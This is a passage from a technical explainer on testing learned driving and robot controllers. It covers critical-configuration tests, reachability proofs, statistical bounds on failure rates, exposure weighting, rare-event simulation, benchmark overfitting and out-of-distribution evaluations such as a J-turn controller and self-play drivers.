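Together, the five passes imply the other 22 passes in the suite, as well as a pass on every untested combination that is no harder than one of the five, such as 22 m/s from 65 m with friction 0.8.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues developed critical-configuration testing to find such boundary cases in traffic. The 2024 version, described in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, breaks driving into short situations in which the tested car has to give way, such as merging onto a main road. The only other vehicles that matter are one arriving on the main road at the speed limit V and one stationary beyond the point where the routes meet.

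If the tested car decides to go, it has to reach the meeting point before the arriving car and then stop behind the stationary one. Let T be the time it needs to get there, B the distance it then needs to stop, x_a the arriving car's distance from the meeting point and x_f the stationary car's distance beyond it. Going is safe if

T ≤ x_a / V  and  B ≤ x_f

If the tested car needs 3 seconds to reach the meeting point and then 6 m to stop, and the speed limit is 15 m/s, going is safe only if the arriving car is at least 45 m away and the stationary car is at least 6 m beyond the meeting point. These exact distances define the critical configuration, the hardest one in which going is safe. The tested car can also wait if it has enough room to stop before the meeting point. Increasing either distance makes the case easier, because any action that was safe remains safe.

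Li, Sifakis and colleagues avoid impossible tests by calculating the limits from the car's own acceleration and braking. They test a few initial speeds and work out which cases at the speeds in between must be safe. Their coverage figure is the share of all safe cases that the tests account for in this way. It is valid only if the controller is determinate and behaves monotonically, a property they call rationality.

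Many controllers are not rational. The 2024 study tested four modular systems (Apollo, Autoware and the built-in autopilots of the simulators CARLA and LGSVL), which have separate programs for tasks such as detecting objects and planning. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested four more (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive), in which learned networks handle driving from sensor data to control.

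Each of the eight systems failed near the point where the safe choice changes from waiting to going, in at least two of the four types of situation tested. Transfuser failed this way in 71.5% of its tests at intersections with yield signs. The researchers deliberately placed the tests close to the critical distances, so these failure rates do not estimate how often the systems would fail in traffic.

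Failures in easier cases weaken the monotonicity argument more. In 3.9% of its lane-change tests, Apollo failed a case that was easier than one it had passed. All four end-to-end systems did the same in one or two types of situation, in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests. The other three modular systems had no such failures, but Autoware never changed lanes in its lane-change tests, so its behavior there was monotonic only because it always waited.

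Some of these failures may come from flaky simulation rather than from the controllers. The 2025 evaluation ran each InterFuser test five times. When InterFuser merged from a standstill, four of the easier cases each had an accident in one of their five runs. A controller that fails 20% of the time has a 33% chance of passing all five runs, so the harder cases may have been just as risky.

The lane-change results are harder to explain by chance. When the arriving car was 20 m away, InterFuser had no accidents in 30 runs with the stationary vehicle at distances from 80 to 280 m, but had accidents in three of five runs with the stationary vehicle at 400 m. Most of the unexpected accidents in these tests happened after InterFuser changed lanes, when the car behind failed to stop. An engineer would need to check whether InterFuser left too little room or the simulated driver reacted badly.

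Testers can check monotonicity with little effort by changing something that should make no difference. In the 2025 study of all eight systems, LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car 35 m away, but waited when the researchers added a second car 45 m away, behind the first. Waiting was also safe, but the change shows that the controller's decision depended on a vehicle that the two-car analysis leaves out.

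### Proofs for every state in a region

For a small network with a few numerical inputs, engineers can sometimes replace the assumption about untested points with a proof. Reachability analysis starts with a region of states instead of a single state. It calculates a range that contains every output the network can produce in that region, then uses that range to calculate a region that contains every possible next state. It repeats these steps until the run ends. If none of the regions includes a collision, no state in the starting region can lead to a collision during the run.

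For instance, a step in the braking example might start with any speed from 19 to 20 m/s and any gap from 60 to 61 m, with friction 0.7. The brake command is lowest (0.365) at 19 m/s and 61 m, and highest (0.412) at 20 m/s and 60 m. After the step, the speed must lie between 18.86 and 19.87 m/s and the gap between 59.00 and 60.05 m.

These ranges are safe but too wide. The calculation for the lowest speed combines a start at 19 m/s with a brake command that occurs only at 20 m/s. The true range of speeds shrinks in this step to about 0.99 m/s, but the calculated range grows to about 1.02 m/s. Over hundreds of steps, the excess can grow until the region includes a collision that could never happen. Engineers then split the first region into smaller ones and try again, which takes more computing time. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, but it does identify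 regions to simulate. Simulations in regions where a safety proof had failed revealed the crashes of the learned car controller that had passed a braking test from 1,000 starting conditions.

Related methods can cover surroundings as well as starting states. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, to look for any arrangement of obstacles, no-fly zones and height limits that would make a drone's mission fail. If the solver finds one, engineers can test that arrangement. If it proves that none exists, the mission is safe for every arrangement within the stated limits. Their drone model is simplified and follows a fixed mission plan rather than a neural network.

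A proof is only as realistic as its model, and the braking calculation assumes constant friction and exact measurements of gap and speed. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues rate formal methods highest for scenario coverage but lowest for realism, because detailed models soon become too large to analyse. Controllers that drive from camera images are especially hard to prove things about, because an image has hundreds of thousands of values or more and nobody has a formula for the set of all images that show a pedestrian stepping into the road.

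### Sifakis's objection, and a reply

Joseph Sifakis, who won the 2007 Turing Award and co-wrote the studies of critical configurations, argues that this leaves self-driving cars without a scientific safety case. In October 2026, the Chinese business outlet Yicai published an interview with Sifakis, 肖 (2026), *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*. Engineers who test any system, Sifakis argued, need a coverage criterion to show that their tests include all the dangerous situations. Ordinary software has such criteria and driving doesn't, so there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. Sifakis also dismissed claims based on ten billion or more simulated miles, unless companies relate those miles to real driving and describe the weather, roads and vehicles. (Since June 2026, Sifakis has advised Caocao, a Chinese company that is building a robotaxi fleet.)

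*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, also supports the claim that no accepted criterion exists. It found that practitioners had no established method for deciding when they had covered enough scenarios. Sifakis's comparison is too favourable to ordinary software, however. A program can fail on an untested input even if its tests execute every line, so meeting a software coverage criterion does not prove that the tests include every danger either.

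The best reply is that people can measure how safe a car is without listing every danger. Cars in real traffic meet conditions as often as those conditions occur, including ones that no designer thought of. Walford (2026), in *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans*, reports a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which Waymo's driverless cars, operating in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The institute also found that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. Still, a difference of this size is evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, and people can gather such evidence without a coverage criterion.

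Scenario tests can also reduce risk without complete coverage. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares them with ordinary test driving. In its simplest case, scenario tests do better if each one is more likely to reveal a failure than a randomly chosen situation from ordinary driving. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 1,000 ordinary situations but in one of every 100 test scenarios. After 500 tests, the chance that the fault is still undiscovered is 61% with ordinary driving and 0.7% with the scenarios. But if none of the scenarios can trigger the fault, running more of them won't reveal it.

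Sifakis's objection therefore applies to the claim that testers have checked every dangerous situation, but not to the claim that a particular fleet crashes less often than people. The crash record is less helpful before a service opens in a new city or switches to a retrained controller. Engineers then have to argue that the new conditions or software are similar enough to the old ones, and that argument again depends on how the controller behaves between the points they have tested.

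## What a count of passed tests says about the failure rate

Testers can use the number of passed tests to put an upper bound on a controller's failure rate, without assuming anything about how it behaves between tests. To do this, they have to draw scenarios at random, in the proportions in which they occur in use.

### From passes to an upper bound

Suppose a controller fails in a share p of all encounters. The chance that it passes n independent, randomly drawn tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which a clean record has a chance of exactly 5%:

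(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n.

| Passes, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 220 | 1.35% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Even if Bench2Drive's 220 routes were random draws from real traffic, a perfect score would be compatible with one failure in every 74 encounters.

The 95% describes the test procedure, not the individual controller. If a laboratory tests 1,000 controllers that each fail 8.9% of the time, about 50 of them will pass all 32 tests. The probability that a controller is unreliable despite passing all the tests also depends on how many unreliable controllers the laboratory receives.

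When some runs fail, testers can use the Clopper-Pearson bound. For k failures in n runs, it is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a chance of 5%:

Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over j = 0 to k

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j runs fail. A single failure in 220 runs raises the bound from 1.35% to 2.14%.

GS and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to show, at 90% confidence, that a controller fails at most 5% of the time. It takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 306 if ten fail. Testers have to choose the number of runs in advance. If they plan 45 runs and extend the test to 77 after a failure, a controller that fails exactly 5% of the time gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 10% to 14.5%.

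### CORE-RL: bounding a sealed controller's failure rate

CORE-RL, the procedure that GS and colleagues published in October 2026, applies this bound to controllers that testers can observe only from outside. They trained four controllers for each of three simulated robots: an ant-like walker, a car and a simple "point" robot. They trained two with the standard methods PPO and TRPO, and two with variants (marked "Lag" below) that also penalise unsafe behaviour. Each controller made 10,000 runs in every test setting, with a new random start and new noise each time. A controller passed a setting if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%.

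Most of the experiments used nine combinations of sensor and actuator noise. If each of nine bounds has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 90%. GS and colleagues therefore divided the 10% by nine and calculated each bound at 98.9% confidence.

Without noise, two of the 12 controllers passed. The table shows six of them:

| Robot and controller | Failed the task | Exceeded the safety budget | Either | Upper bound | Verdict |
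|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO | 1.46% | 99.78% | 99.88% | 99.94% | Fail |
| Ant, TRPO-Lag | 0.81% | 0% | 0.81% | 1.04% | Pass |
| Car, PPO | 0% | 19.52% | 19.52% | 20.44% | Fail |
| Car, PPO-Lag | 10.10% | 3.74% | 13.69% | 14.49% | Fail |
| Car, TRPO-Lag | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | Fail |
| Point, TRPO-Lag | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | Pass |

The car's PPO controller completed its task in all 10,000 runs but exceeded its safety budget in almost a fifth of them. PPO-Lag would have passed a test that measured only safety. TRPO-Lag failed in fewer than 5% of its runs, but even 10,000 runs were too few to show that its true failure rate was below 5%.

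The point robot's TRPO-Lag controller still passed with random noise scaled to 10% of its action range, failing in 2.96% of runs. With noise scaled to 5% of its observation range, it failed in 38.89%. Yet it passed in all nine settings with the disturbances that the paper calls adversarial, so these were not the worst case. The researchers may have scaled the two kinds of noise differently.

The verdicts also depend on the safety budget. GS and colleagues trained the Lag controllers to a cost limit of 25 but tested them with a budget of 100. For the ant's TRPO-Lag controller under adversarial noise, the average upper bound over the nine settings was 3.2% with a budget of 100 and 79.5% with 25. A customer using this procedure needs to fix the budget before seeing any results. The researchers also trained only one controller per method and robot, so the bounds apply to those 12 controllers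 and not to the training methods.

CORE-RL's bound on average performance is much weaker than the bound on the failure rate. The point robot's TRPO-Lag controller earned an average of 21.72 points per run, but the guaranteed lower bound on that average was −278.27. The guarantee uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a looser bound when the range of possible scores is wider, and the gap of 300 points implies an assumed range of 20,000. The bound on the failure rate avoids this problem because each run is scored only 0 or 1.

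### Why the formula fails for a hand-chosen suite

The CORE-RL bounds hold for the starts and noise that the simulator draws at random. In a fixed suite, a person or a search program has chosen the scenarios. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* defines the failure rate in use as the probability that the controller fails in a scenario drawn from the operational profile. This profile is a distribution that gives each situation its probability in actual operation. The share of failures in a hand-chosen suite can be higher or lower than the failure rate in use.

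The second braking controller, which never brakes above 22 m/s, passes 26 of the 31 solvable scenarios, or 84%. With that same score, it would stop in time whenever possible in a town where nobody exceeds 20 m/s, but would hit every obstacle on a motorway where everyone drives at 25 m/s.

Counting reruns as separate tests can make the bound on the failure rate too low. If testers run 220 scenarios ten times each and every run passes, putting n = 2,200 into the formula gives a bound of 0.14%. But when the simulator is exactly repeatable, the extra 1,980 runs add no information, and the bound is 1.35% at best. If a scenario's result varies between runs, rerunning it helps measure how often it fails, but does not show how the controller handles other scenarios.

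Tests that aren't identical can also have correlated results. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, each job starts from whatever state the previous jobs left. The paper warns that treating the jobs as independent would underestimate the uncertainty, so the whole run has to be the statistical unit. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) similarly treats each robot session as one unit because all the attempts in a session share an initial arrangement of objects and the same lighting.

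A standard formula shows how much related tests are worth. If testers make m trials with each object, and a share ρ of the variation in results comes from differences between objects, then n trials are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ten objects, ten trials each and ρ = 0.5, 100 trials are worth about 18. Additional objects would improve the estimate much more than additional trials with the same ten.

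### How many trials robot studies run

Trials on a real robot are slow, and most studies run few of them. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gives 10 to 60 trials as a common range for evaluating robot arms. Arkhangelskiy examined 13 recent papers on robots that follow written instructions. They typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported a confidence interval.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for controlling multi-fingered robot hands. Of the 89 papers with real-robot experiments, 19 never state the number of trials. Among the 39 papers that give a number for each task or condition, the most common is 10 trials and the median is 15.

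The uncertainty at these sizes is large. The table gives 95% intervals for a controller that succeeds in 80% of its trials, calculated with the Wilson formula that Abuelsamen recommends:

| Trials | Successes | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% |

Abuelsamen calculates that estimating a success rate near 50% with an interval of ten percentage points either side takes about 100 trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two controllers with success rates of 60% and 70%, testers need about 356 independent trials of each. Many published improvements of ten points from 20 trials could therefore be due to chance.

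Recording more than a pass or fail can reduce the number of trials needed. Arkhangelskiy compared the full distribution of times controllers took to move an object between bins. Thirty trials per controller and object were enough to distinguish two pairs of similar controllers, though not the two best. He estimates that comparing success rates alone would need 600 to 1,500 paired trials to detect a difference of five percentage points. However, his test detects any difference between the distributions, including a difference in speed between controllers that fail equally often, so a buyer who cares mainly about rare accidents would still have to count them.

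### Weighting situations by exposure

A fixed suite can support a bound on the failure rate in use if testers add two things: the exposure of each class of situation, and random tests within each class. Let wᵢ be the share of encounters that belong to class i, uᵢ the upper bound on the failure rate in that class, and w₀ the share of encounters that belong to no class in the suite. Then

failure rate in use ≤ w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₀

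The last term is not multiplied by a failure rate because the suite provides no evidence about those situations, and the controller might fail in all of them.

Suppose the makers of the braking controller divide encounters with stationary obstacles by road surface. They run the following tests on a new version, drawing speeds and gaps at random according to how often they occur on each surface. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, they calculate each of the three bounds at 98.3% confidence.

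| Surface | Share of encounters | Tests | Failures | Upper bound | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 3,000 | 0 | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| Wet | 9% | 1,000 | 0 | 0.41% | 0.04% |
| Slippery | 0.9% | 100 | 2 | 7.5% | 0.07% |
| Not in the suite | 0.1% | none | – | 100% | 0.10% |
| Total | 100% | 4,100 | 2 | | 0.33% |

More tests would reduce the first three contributions but not the fourth. If a suite represents 99.9% of encounters, the upper bound on the failure rate cannot fall below 1 in 1,000, however many tests the controller passes.

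The bound depends as much on the share of each type of encounter as on the test results. In a winter month, 10% of encounters might be on slippery roads and 80.9% on dry ones. The same controller with the same test results would then have a bound of 1.0%, three times as high.

The method in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) also needs the exposure of each functional scenario and the probability of each concrete scenario within it. A grid of evenly spaced values doesn't provide those probabilities, because it gives an 80 m gap the same weight as a 40 m one regardless of how often each occurs.

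*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) measures exposure in occurrences per hour of driving, which makes a failure rate easier to judge. If the car meets a stationary obstacle twice an hour, a failure rate of 0.33% means a collision about every 150 hours. The paper also calculates a range of parameter values that traffic exceeds only at a chosen rate per hour. Testers could use the same calculation to find the part of w₀ that comes from extreme values of known parameters, such as very high speeds.

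Some failures do more harm than others. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies the probability of a crash by its severity and by the scenario's exposure, then adds up the products over all scenarios in the operational domain. A rare scenario with fatal crashes can therefore add more to the total than a common one with minor damage.

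### Estimating the share of unseen situations

Testers cannot count situations that they have never seen, but they can estimate how common these are. The Good-Turing estimate, which dates from 1953, uses the types of situation that appear exactly once in a sample:

estimated probability that the next encounter is of a new type = (types seen once) / (encounters recorded)

The estimate can be justified by leaving out each encounter in turn and checking whether the rest of the log contains another of the same type. It doesn't if that type appeared only once, so the share of encounters that would have been new is the number of types seen once divided by the number of encounters. If a log of 10,000 encounters contains 12 types that appear once, the estimate is 0.12%.

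This estimate requires no assumption about how many types exist, but it can be imprecise. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites a general bound of 1/n on the average squared error. For n = 10,000 encounters, that allows a typical error of up to one percentage point, eight times the estimate in the example. The actual error is often much smaller, but a tester relying on this bound alone needs about a million encounters to guarantee a typical error of about 0.1 percentage points. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which uses the estimate to decide when a clustering program can stop, warns that the estimate varies so much in small samples that the program might stop too early.

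The result also depends on how finely the tester divides situations into types. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied 1,533 five-second windows of recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. The windows overlap in time, so they are not independent draws. Classifying them by activity gave 14 types. Adding sensor tilt and movement intensity gave 78, with fewer examples of each. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability fell in types with fewer than five examples. The same problem arises in driving, where "pedestrian crossing" may appear thousands of times in a log but "pedestrian with a pram crossing behind a bus in low sun" appears once or never.

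Coarse types can make the Good-Turing estimate falsely reassuring. In the study of the highD motorway recordings, no combination of tag and category appeared only once, so the estimate was zero. The estimate applies only to further encounters from the same places, described with the same list of types.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues postulate a new category with a chosen probability and calculate how much data it would take to find it along with all the known ones. For a single category, this calculation is the zero-failure formula again. A category that makes up 1 in 10,000 encounters takes 29,956 random encounters to find with 95% certainty. After finding it once, the tester would still need many more examples to bound the failure rate within that category.

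### Long tails

Rare situations matter most when there are many kinds of them. Koopman (2018) illustrates this with two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, while the second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles.

After a billion test miles, each car has encountered about 1,000 surprises. The first has encountered each kind of surprise it can face about ten times, and its engineers may have fixed them all. The second has encountered only about 1% of the kinds it can face. If its engineers fix all of those, the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

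The two cars have the same failure rate during testing, but their Good-Turing estimates differ. Almost every kind of surprise the first car has met has occurred more than once, so its next surprise will almost certainly be of a familiar kind. About 990 of the second car's 1,000 surprises were of kinds that occurred only once, so there is about a 99% chance that its next surprise will be of a new kind. Engineers can therefore estimate how much their repairs will help if they record the cause of each failure and whether they had seen that cause before.

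The number of faults that engineers have fixed is less informative. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation* cites a 1980 study of large IBM programs in which more than 60% of faults each caused, on average, one failure per 5,000 years of operation. Fixing hundreds of such faults found by a search may reduce the failure rate less than fixing one common fault found in ordinary driving.

### Making rare failures frequent in simulation

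Serious accidents are so rare that random tests may never produce enough of them. In 2016, researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety (Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* reproduces the abstract). Human drivers in the United States were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Less serious crashes are far more common, so comparing a fleet's rate of those with human drivers' would take much less time.

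Simulation can shorten testing by making dangerous events more common and then correcting the estimated failure rate for the change. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of a car following another, where almost every combination of speed and distance is harmless but abrupt braking near the edge of safe operation causes a collision. Suppose the car in front brakes hard in 1 of every 100,000 encounters, and the controller crashes in one in ten of those encounters and in no others. The crash rate is then one in a million, and ordinary random simulation would need about 100 million runs to produce 100 crashes.

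Now suppose the tester makes the car in front brake hard in half of the runs. Among 2,000 runs, about 1,000 have hard braking and 100 end in a crash. Hard braking is 50,000 times as common in the simulation as in traffic, so each crash gets a weight of 1/50,000:

100 × (1/50,000) / 2,000 = 1/1,000,000

The tester can estimate the failure rate with a standard error of about 10% from 2,000 runs instead of 100 million. The method is importance sampling, which is also used to evaluate a new controller from an old log. Here the weights correct for altered traffic instead of altered actions, and the tester can run the new controller directly.

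Testers rarely know in advance which events cause crashes. In 2023, Feng and colleagues addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* by training simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most likely to matter. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

Other methods estimate the failure rate in stages. A tester runs 1,000 random scenarios, keeps the 100 with the smallest margins, uses them to create 1,000 new scenarios that are at least as close to failure, and repeats the process. If one run in ten advances at each of six stages, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, after about 6,000 runs. The standard error is at least 23% of the estimate, and larger if the new scenarios resemble the ones they came from. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*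 (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues) presents a more elaborate method of this kind, which also uses earlier runs to guide its search for failures.

All these methods estimate the crash rate in the simulated traffic. If real drivers brake hard in 1 of every 10,000 encounters instead of the simulated 1 in 100,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and the 10% standard error doesn't reflect this difference. The estimate also depends on how simulated drivers react. In ReactSim-Bench, the collision count changed several-fold with the traffic model. A method that concentrates on hard braking may also produce almost no runs with another danger, such as an object falling from a lorry. The estimated failure rate will then be low, with a small standard error. Testers can check the traffic model against recorded driving, but recordings contain few of the rare events that most affect the estimate.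 They can also correct the simulated results with a small number of real trials, as *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does for robots.

### When repeated testing turns a suite into training data

A bound also assumes that nobody has used the test results to change the controller. Suppose a controller fails in 5% of encounters, and its makers test it on 220 randomly drawn scenarios. It fails about 11. They retrain it on those 11 until it passes all 220. The formula then gives a bound of 1.35%, but if the retraining fixed only those 11 scenarios and very similar ones, the controller still fails in almost 5% of encounters.

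In the braking suite, for example, someone could add a rule that makes the stand-in controller brake fully throughout any run that starts at 15 m/s from 40 or 60 m, or at 20 m/s from 60 or 80 m. The controller would then pass all 31 solvable scenarios but still hit the obstacle on a slippery road when starting at 16 m/s from 60 m. A learned controller is unlikely to store such an exact exception, and retraining usually helps in nearby situations too, but the score on the old suite can't show how far the improvement extends.

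*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation* makes a more optimistic assumption about repair. In its simplest version, once engineers find a failure, they can remove the whole region of conditions that causes it without creating new failures. Retraining a network guarantees neither result. Changing the weights can break behaviour that worked before, so engineers strictly need to rerun the tests and count the passes again for every retrained controller.

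Engineers can overfit a suite even if they never train the controller on it. Suppose they make 20 equally good versions of a controller, each with a true pass rate of 90%, and keep the one that does best on 100 scenarios. If the versions' results vary independently, the winner will score about 95%, roughly five points above its true pass rate, by luck.

Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboLab* that popular robot benchmarks encourage overfitting because developers train and test in almost the same simulated environments. On their own 120-task benchmark, they tested only controllers trained on recordings of real robots. The best succeeded in 28.0% of attempts, whereas leading models reach about 98% on LIBERO's standard tasks. Overfitting does not explain the whole gap, because the tasks and training data also differ. RoboLab is public, so developers could now train on it too.

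Testing on held-out scenarios can restore a valid bound on the failure rate. An independent tester draws these scenarios at random after the developers have frozen the controller, and keeps them secret. A controller that still fails 5% of the time has about a 1 in 80,000 chance of passing 220 such scenarios, so the new test would almost certainly detect a repair that fixed only the old scenarios.

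Each further use of the same secret scenarios weakens the protection. To allow for testing up to 20 versions on them, the tester can divide the 5% by 20, which raises the bound for a clean record from 1.35% to 2.7%. This bound holds even if the developers revise the controller after each rejection, provided that the tester tells them only that the version was rejected and stops at the first version that passes every scenario. If the tester shows them which scenarios the controller failed, they can train on those, and the tester has to draw new ones.

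Any situation that the tester's program cannot produce, such as a bend in the road, still counts towards w₀.

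## Controllers that pass their tests and fail under other conditions

Several teams have tested high-scoring learned controllers in situations that the developers had left out. The scores usually fell, sometimes almost to zero, but some of these drops came from faults in the new tests rather than in the controllers.

### A J-turn controller outside its training conditions

In a J-turn, a car accelerates in reverse, spins through 180 degrees and drives on forwards without changing its direction of travel. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested G-Maneuver, a controller for this manoeuvre. G-Maneuver produces a schedule of five phases, each with fixed commands and a condition for moving to the next, rather than choosing a new action at every step. The two most important conditions are the reverse speed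 at which the car starts to steer and the angle it has turned through when it starts to counter-steer.

AI language models tuned the schedule over 100 rounds of simulated trials, always on dry asphalt and from the same starting state. The reported success rate under those conditions was 90.11%. Chandra Shekar and colleagues then varied six parameters in CARLA, with no other road users present:

| Parameter | Values |
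|---|---|
| Weather, with road friction | clear (0.9), cloudy (0.9), fog (0.85), rain (0.6) |
| Wait between placing the car and starting | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s |
| Reverse speed at which steering starts | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s |
| Angle at which counter-steering starts | 75°, 90°, 105° |
| Time of day | day, night |
| Recording time after the manoeuvre | 0, 5, 10 s |

The last two should make no difference, so they serve as a check on the test itself. The researchers ran each of the 1,152 combinations once. To pass, the car had to turn by 170 to 190 degrees while the controller was active. For the last half-second, it also had to rotate at no more than 20 degrees a second, with at most 15 degrees between the direction it pointed and the direction it was moving.

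The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%) and met both requirements in 195 (16.9%). It turned too little in 666 trials, including 299 in which it turned less than 30 degrees, and too far in 271.

### How much of the drop came from the surroundings

Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute almost all of the drop to the test conditions, but two of the six parameters are the controller's own switching thresholds, which don't change with the weather or the road.

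Six of the 12 pairs of thresholds produced no accepted trials. The best pair produced 54 accepted trials out of 96, or 56%. If the trained thresholds were about as good as that pair, changed surroundings would explain the fall from 90% to 56%, and changed thresholds the fall from 56% to 17%. The paper doesn't give the trained thresholds, so this split is only a rough guide.

Much of the effect of the surroundings comes from the half-second wait. No trial with that wait passed in any weather, most likely because the simulator had just placed the car in the scene and it was still settling on its suspension. A real car might behave similarly just after hitting a bump, but it would not be dropped into a scene as the simulated car was. Excluding those trials, the best pair of thresholds passed 54 of 72, or 75%.

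Fog had the lowest acceptance rate of any weather, 4.9% against 20.1% in clear conditions. However, the car was already rolling at 0.49 m/s when the fog trials began, so the study cannot separate the effect of fog from that of the initial speed. Only 14 fog trials passed in the whole grid. Even if all 14 used the best pair of thresholds, that pair must have passed at least 40 (74%) of its 54 trials that had neither fog nor the half-second wait, and it may have passed all of them. Rain had the lowest friction but did no visible harm, since 22.6% of the rain trials passed.

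The controller may therefore have worked nearly as well as reported in much of the new weather, as long as it started from rest with a settled car and switched phases at the right moments. The 16.9% is an average over a grid in which fog and the half-second wait each make up a quarter of the trials, regardless of how rare they are in use. Time of day and recording time had almost no effect, as intended, so the grid covers only about 192 different situations, with six runs of each.

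Part of the drop may also come from a change in measurement. The training objective used the car's final heading, but under the new rule, measurement stops when the controller hands back control. Scoring the original development runs under the new rule would show how much this matters, but the paper doesn't report those scores.

### A score that ranked a failing setting first

The simulator's built-in score counted a trial as a success if the turn, measured over the whole recording, was within 25 degrees of 180 and no collision was flagged. This score disagreed with the researchers' rule on 191 trials. Of the 156 trials it counted as successes, only 80 passed the researchers' rule. It also rejected 115 trials that the researchers' rule accepted, 73 of them only because resetting the scene had raised a collision flag.

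The best setting also depended on the scoring rule. The built-in score was highest when steering began at 18 m/s and counter-steering at 105 degrees, with 54.2% of trials counted as successes. Under the researchers' rule, none of those 96 trials completed the manoeuvre. The car typically stopped turning at about 158 degrees and drifted the rest of the way after the controller had handed back control.

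The researchers also checked whether fewer trials could reveal the same pattern. Their search begins at the corners of the grid, where every parameter except the weather has its lowest or highest value. When one point passes and another on the same line fails, the search tests the point halfway between them. It then samples the middle of the grid and tests all the neighbours of every pass. On the logged results, the search found 181 of the 195 passes in 631 trials.

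Those 631 trials included every value of every parameter, which is 100% coverage by the simplest measure. But at two pairs of thresholds, the search tried 68 points that all failed and missed all 14 that passed. For a controller that usually passes, a search like this could miss a small region of failures in the same way.

Only two runs used a real car, a Mini Cooper reversing at about 6 m/s, which turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees. The researchers chose a speed at which the simulation predicted the turn could succeed, so these runs do not test any predicted failure. They are also weak evidence about the success rate. At 6 m/s, the best thresholds passed 44% of simulated trials, and a controller with that success rate has a 19% chance of succeeding twice in a row.

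The simulator's physics may also have caused some of the failures. In accepted trials, the average peak sideways acceleration was 17 m/s², about twice what tyres can produce with a friction coefficient of 0.9.

### Drivers trained only with copies of themselves

In self-play, one network drives every car in the simulation during training, so it learns in traffic made up of copies of itself. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained such a network and then put it among other kinds of drivers. They used 1,000 busy situations from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the tested car caused a collision:

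| Tested controller | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play network | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 21.2 |
| SMART (learned from recordings) | 3.5 | 14.3 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 |

The self-play network caused eight times as many collisions with IDM traffic as with copies of itself. The researchers conclude that it had overfitted to its training partners. But SMART also caused four times as many collisions with IDM traffic as with self-play traffic, although it had trained with neither. Self-play cars may simply be easier to drive among, because they are good at avoiding collisions.

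The results with SMART traffic are better evidence of overfitting. Replacing self-play traffic with SMART traffic barely affected the other two controllers, but it raised the self-play network's collision rate from 0.5% to 4.6%. More training didn't steadily reduce the network's collision rate with IDM traffic over 100 billion steps of simulated driving, and a more detailed reward made the gap larger.

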